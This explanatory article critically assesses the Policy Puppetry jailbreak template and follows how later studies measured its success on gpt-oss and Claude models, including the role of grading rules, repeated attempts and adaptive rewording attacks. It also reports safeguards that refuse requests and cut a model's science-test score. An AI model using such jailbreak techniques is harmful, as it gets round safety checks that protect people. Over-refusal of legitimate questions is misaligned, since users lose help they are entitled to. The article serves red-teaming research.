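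Both successes were in extracting system prompts, while HiddenLayer's results table is about harmful content. The extracted text may not have been real. The user noticed that Claude's version changed a little from run to run, although a model copying a fixed text should produce nearly the same words each time. The text also gave the date as January 2024, more than a year before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the user had supplied no system prompt, there was nothing to extract, and the model probably made up a plausible one. HiddenLayer didn't describe checking its own extracted prompts against the real ones, so the same doubt applies to its two screenshots.

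Another reader wrote that Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered the question without any special prompt. Perplexity was not on HiddenLayer's list, but the comment is still relevant because none of these tests included a control in which the model was given the plain request. If a model will answer the plain request, its answer to the same request inside the template is no evidence of a bypass.

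### The one measured test

Shuo Chen and colleagues ran that control in *Strong but Brittle*, first released in October 2025 and later revised. They mainly studied four new attacks on reasoning models and included Policy Puppetry as a baseline for comparison. Researchers who propose new attacks have little reason to tune a baseline carefully, so their figures may understate what a determined user of the template could achieve.

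The team copied the template from HiddenLayer's report and filled its slot with 1,883 harmful requests from five public benchmarks. The main targets were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two downloadable reasoning models that OpenAI released in August 2025 and trained to reason about safety policies before answering.

Four automated graders judged the answers. One counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Two were classifiers, Llama Guard and one from the HarmBench benchmark. The last gave each answer a harm score from 0 (refused or harmless) to 1 (specific and harmful) and counted any score above 0.1 as a success. The table shows Policy Puppetry's attack success rate, averaged over the four graders.

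| Benchmark | Requests | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| CatQA | 550 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | 6.3% | 10.9% |

Chen and colleagues write that the method's success rates and harm scores are "below 10%". That is wrong for HarmBench on both models and for JBB-Behaviors on the larger one. It is true only of the average success rates, which are about 8% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger when weighted by the number of requests. HarmBench supplied about a fifth of the requests but between two-thirds and three-quarters of the successes, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why.

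The template clearly made HarmBench requests more likely to succeed. Without any attack, the same requests succeeded only about 2% of the time on the smaller model and 1% on the larger. A tester would have called the template a moderately effective bypass based on HarmBench but a failure based on CatQA.

The successful answers were not especially harmful on average. On HarmBench, 31.75% of the smaller model's answers scored above 0.1, but the average over all its answers was only 0.118. The answers above 0.1 therefore averaged at most about 0.37, which assumes that all the others scored zero. The team also asked five people to rate the smaller model's answers to 40 randomly chosen JBB-Behaviors requests, and their ratings for Policy Puppetry averaged zero.

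The template did better on three other reasoning models, for which the team reported only harm scores. Across the five benchmarks, its average score ranged from 0.16 to 0.24 on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, from 0.22 to 0.33 on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and from 0.38 to 0.41 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model trained to imitate R1. One of the team's own attacks had outperformed Policy Puppetry on gpt-oss, succeeding on more than 60% of requests in every benchmark, but it scored lower than Policy Puppetry on all three of these models.

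Those three sets of scores are harder to interpret because the team published no scores for plain requests. The distilled DeepSeek model scored about the same with two other baseline attacks, which may mean it had little safety training to overcome. If so, the template accounts for only part of the 0.4.

None of this is a direct replication. HiddenLayer's table includes none of the five models, although the distilled one is related to two families in it. All five are reasoning models, for which HiddenLayer prescribed adjustments, but the team did not describe any. OpenAI released gpt-oss four months after HiddenLayer published the template, so OpenAI had time to train those models against that exact text. The low rates therefore do not show that any "Yes" in the table was false.

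These results do count against HiddenLayer's "point-and-shoot" claim, because the published prompt would have worked on fewer than one in ten requests to either gpt-oss model. The experiment also comes closer than anything HiddenLayer published to the test that Zou and colleagues used in 2023, with new requests and new models.

### How a "Yes" and a low rate can both be true

HiddenLayer needed only one success to write "Yes" in its table, so a team could honestly record "Yes" for a model that refuses 19 times out of 20. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a prompt that works 5% of the time, that chance is about 64% in 20 tries (1 − 0.95^20) and more than 99% in 100 tries.

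Chen and colleagues' rates measure something slightly different from the p in this formula. They had each model always choose its most likely next word, so repeating a prompt would normally have produced the same answer. Their 5% would mean that 5% of the requests worked, and the formula then describes a tester who draws 20 requests at random and stops at the first success. HiddenLayer's table does not show which request produced each "Yes", so a tester could have filled it in this way.

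Repeating a request helps less than its average success rate would suggest, because some requests are much harder than others. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried another fixed template, DeepInception, with 50 requests on the small open model Vicuna-7B. It succeeded on 32% of the requests when the model gave one answer to each, and on 66% when it gave five. If every request had the same 32% chance each time, five answers should have produced at least one success on about 85% of them.

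In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the same 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, another small open model. In the main benchmark, with one answer per request, none had succeeded under any of three grading methods. When the team collected 100 answers to each request, half of the requests succeeded at least once under the grading method that checked for specific, convincing answers. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at roughly 42%, by a subjective standard.

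Llama 2 is an old model, and current models may be more resistant. But the experiment shows that repeated attempts alone can sometimes produce what looks like a bypass. A "Yes" reported without the number of attempts or a comparison with plain requests could reflect the template, the number of tries, or both.

### How much depends on the grading rule?

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the success rate depends on the grading method. They ran eight attacks, not including Policy Puppetry, on three small open models and graded the results in three ways. The average success rate was 68.3% when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, 26.8% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing, and 20.0% when they used a classifier trained on human preferences.

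The gap was widest for an attack that translated requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time by the refusal-phrase count, but 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the answers. The team read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that in 31 of them Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or providing anything useful.

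Neither grader was always stricter, so readers can't simply correct for the difference. DeepInception scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model, while the translation attack scored far higher with the classifier. Graders can also be wrong. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight existing grading methods on a shared set of answers, counting an attack as successful only if the model had understood the harmful request and answered it completely. For two of the methods, including one from HarmBench, only about 53% of reported successes met that standard.

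Policy Puppetry's measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. On HarmBench with gpt-oss-120b, Chen and colleagues got 38.5% by counting answers without refusal phrases and 11% with HarmBench's classifier. Their 28.9% figure is an average across four definitions of success, and they could have defensibly reported either the highest or the lowest result instead. HiddenLayer stated no grading rule, so its "Yes" could be based on any of these definitions.

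### Was the weakness "difficult to patch"?

HiddenLayer called the weakness "difficult to patch" because it traced the cause to training on policy-related text. On its companion page, HiddenLayer considered only two remedies. Developers could retrain the model, but HiddenLayer expected this to make other tricks possible. They could also filter the relevant material out of the training data, but HiddenLayer said this had proved infeasible for other unwanted content.

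That list leaves out safeguards a developer builds around its own model. Anthropic had already published the filters that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts, and it has since released models with further safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 refuse some requests and divert others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A developer can add such safeguards without finding the root of a weakness in the training data.

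Safeguards around a model can evidently make it much worse at legitimate tasks, as HiddenLayer had warned retraining could. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.2% to 55.6% when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers.

"Difficult" is too weak a word for models that anyone can download, because a developer can release a safer version but cannot change the copies people already have. Nine of HiddenLayer's 21 entries are models of this kind: the five Llama models, the two from DeepSeek, Qwen2.5 and Mixtral. If the template worked on those files in April 2025, it still works on them under the same settings.

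The best evidence on newer models comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated attacks to test Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted a success only when at least four of five AI judges from different companies agreed that the answer was harmful. The table gives the success rates for three of the approaches.

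| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed ways of disguising or reframing a request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting in response to the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Policy Puppetry was not among the fixed methods, but those methods almost always failed, which suggests that Anthropic has become good at stopping well-known templates. At Opus 4.8's rate of 0.17%, an attacker would need about 400 independent tries for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 14 at 5%. If HiddenLayer's published prompt now behaves like these templates, it is close to useless against the two models on which Franco tested them.

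By contrast, attacks that adapt mostly succeeded within one or two rewrites, and an AI attacker did the rewriting without a human expert. The success rate was lower on Fable 5 partly because it answered less often. Among attempts that drew any response, repeated rewriting succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. Anthropic's progress against this kind of attack seems to have come largely from getting the model to decline more often.

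The results for Fable 5.1 resemble the pattern HiddenLayer predicted, in which fixing one problem opens another. Compared with Fable 5, it was about half as vulnerable to repeated rewriting in the child-safety category, but about 18 times as vulnerable to persuasive rewording overall. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference, and the study cannot show that one change caused the other. Persuasive rewording is also the closest of these methods to Policy Puppetry, because its strategies include appeals to authority. A new model could therefore become vulnerable to official-sounding requests again, even after its developer had blocked every published template.

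Other developers' models are also still vulnerable to new attacks. Chen and colleagues tried two of their own attacks on closed models, though not HiddenLayer's template. The more effective one succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-5 and 38% of those to Opus 4.8. However, they leniently counted any harm score above 0.1 as a success, and the average score on Opus 4.8 was only 0.14.

HiddenLayer's claim therefore holds up better for the general problem than for its own prompt. Developers can evidently make fixed templates fail, but they have not yet stopped attackers who keep changing the wording. Policy-style text falls between these two cases, since it worked on several models in the 2026 agent competition, but none of the combinations that Timm and colleagues tried succeeded on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

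No known test gives attempt counts for HiddenLayer's template on any of the 21 entries in its original list, or on the leading models of late 2026. Providers may have changed or withdrawn the hosted versions from April 2025, so if the template failed on those models now, that would be weak evidence against the original result. The nine downloadable models can still be tested fairly with only the published template, a public set of requests and a stated grading rule.
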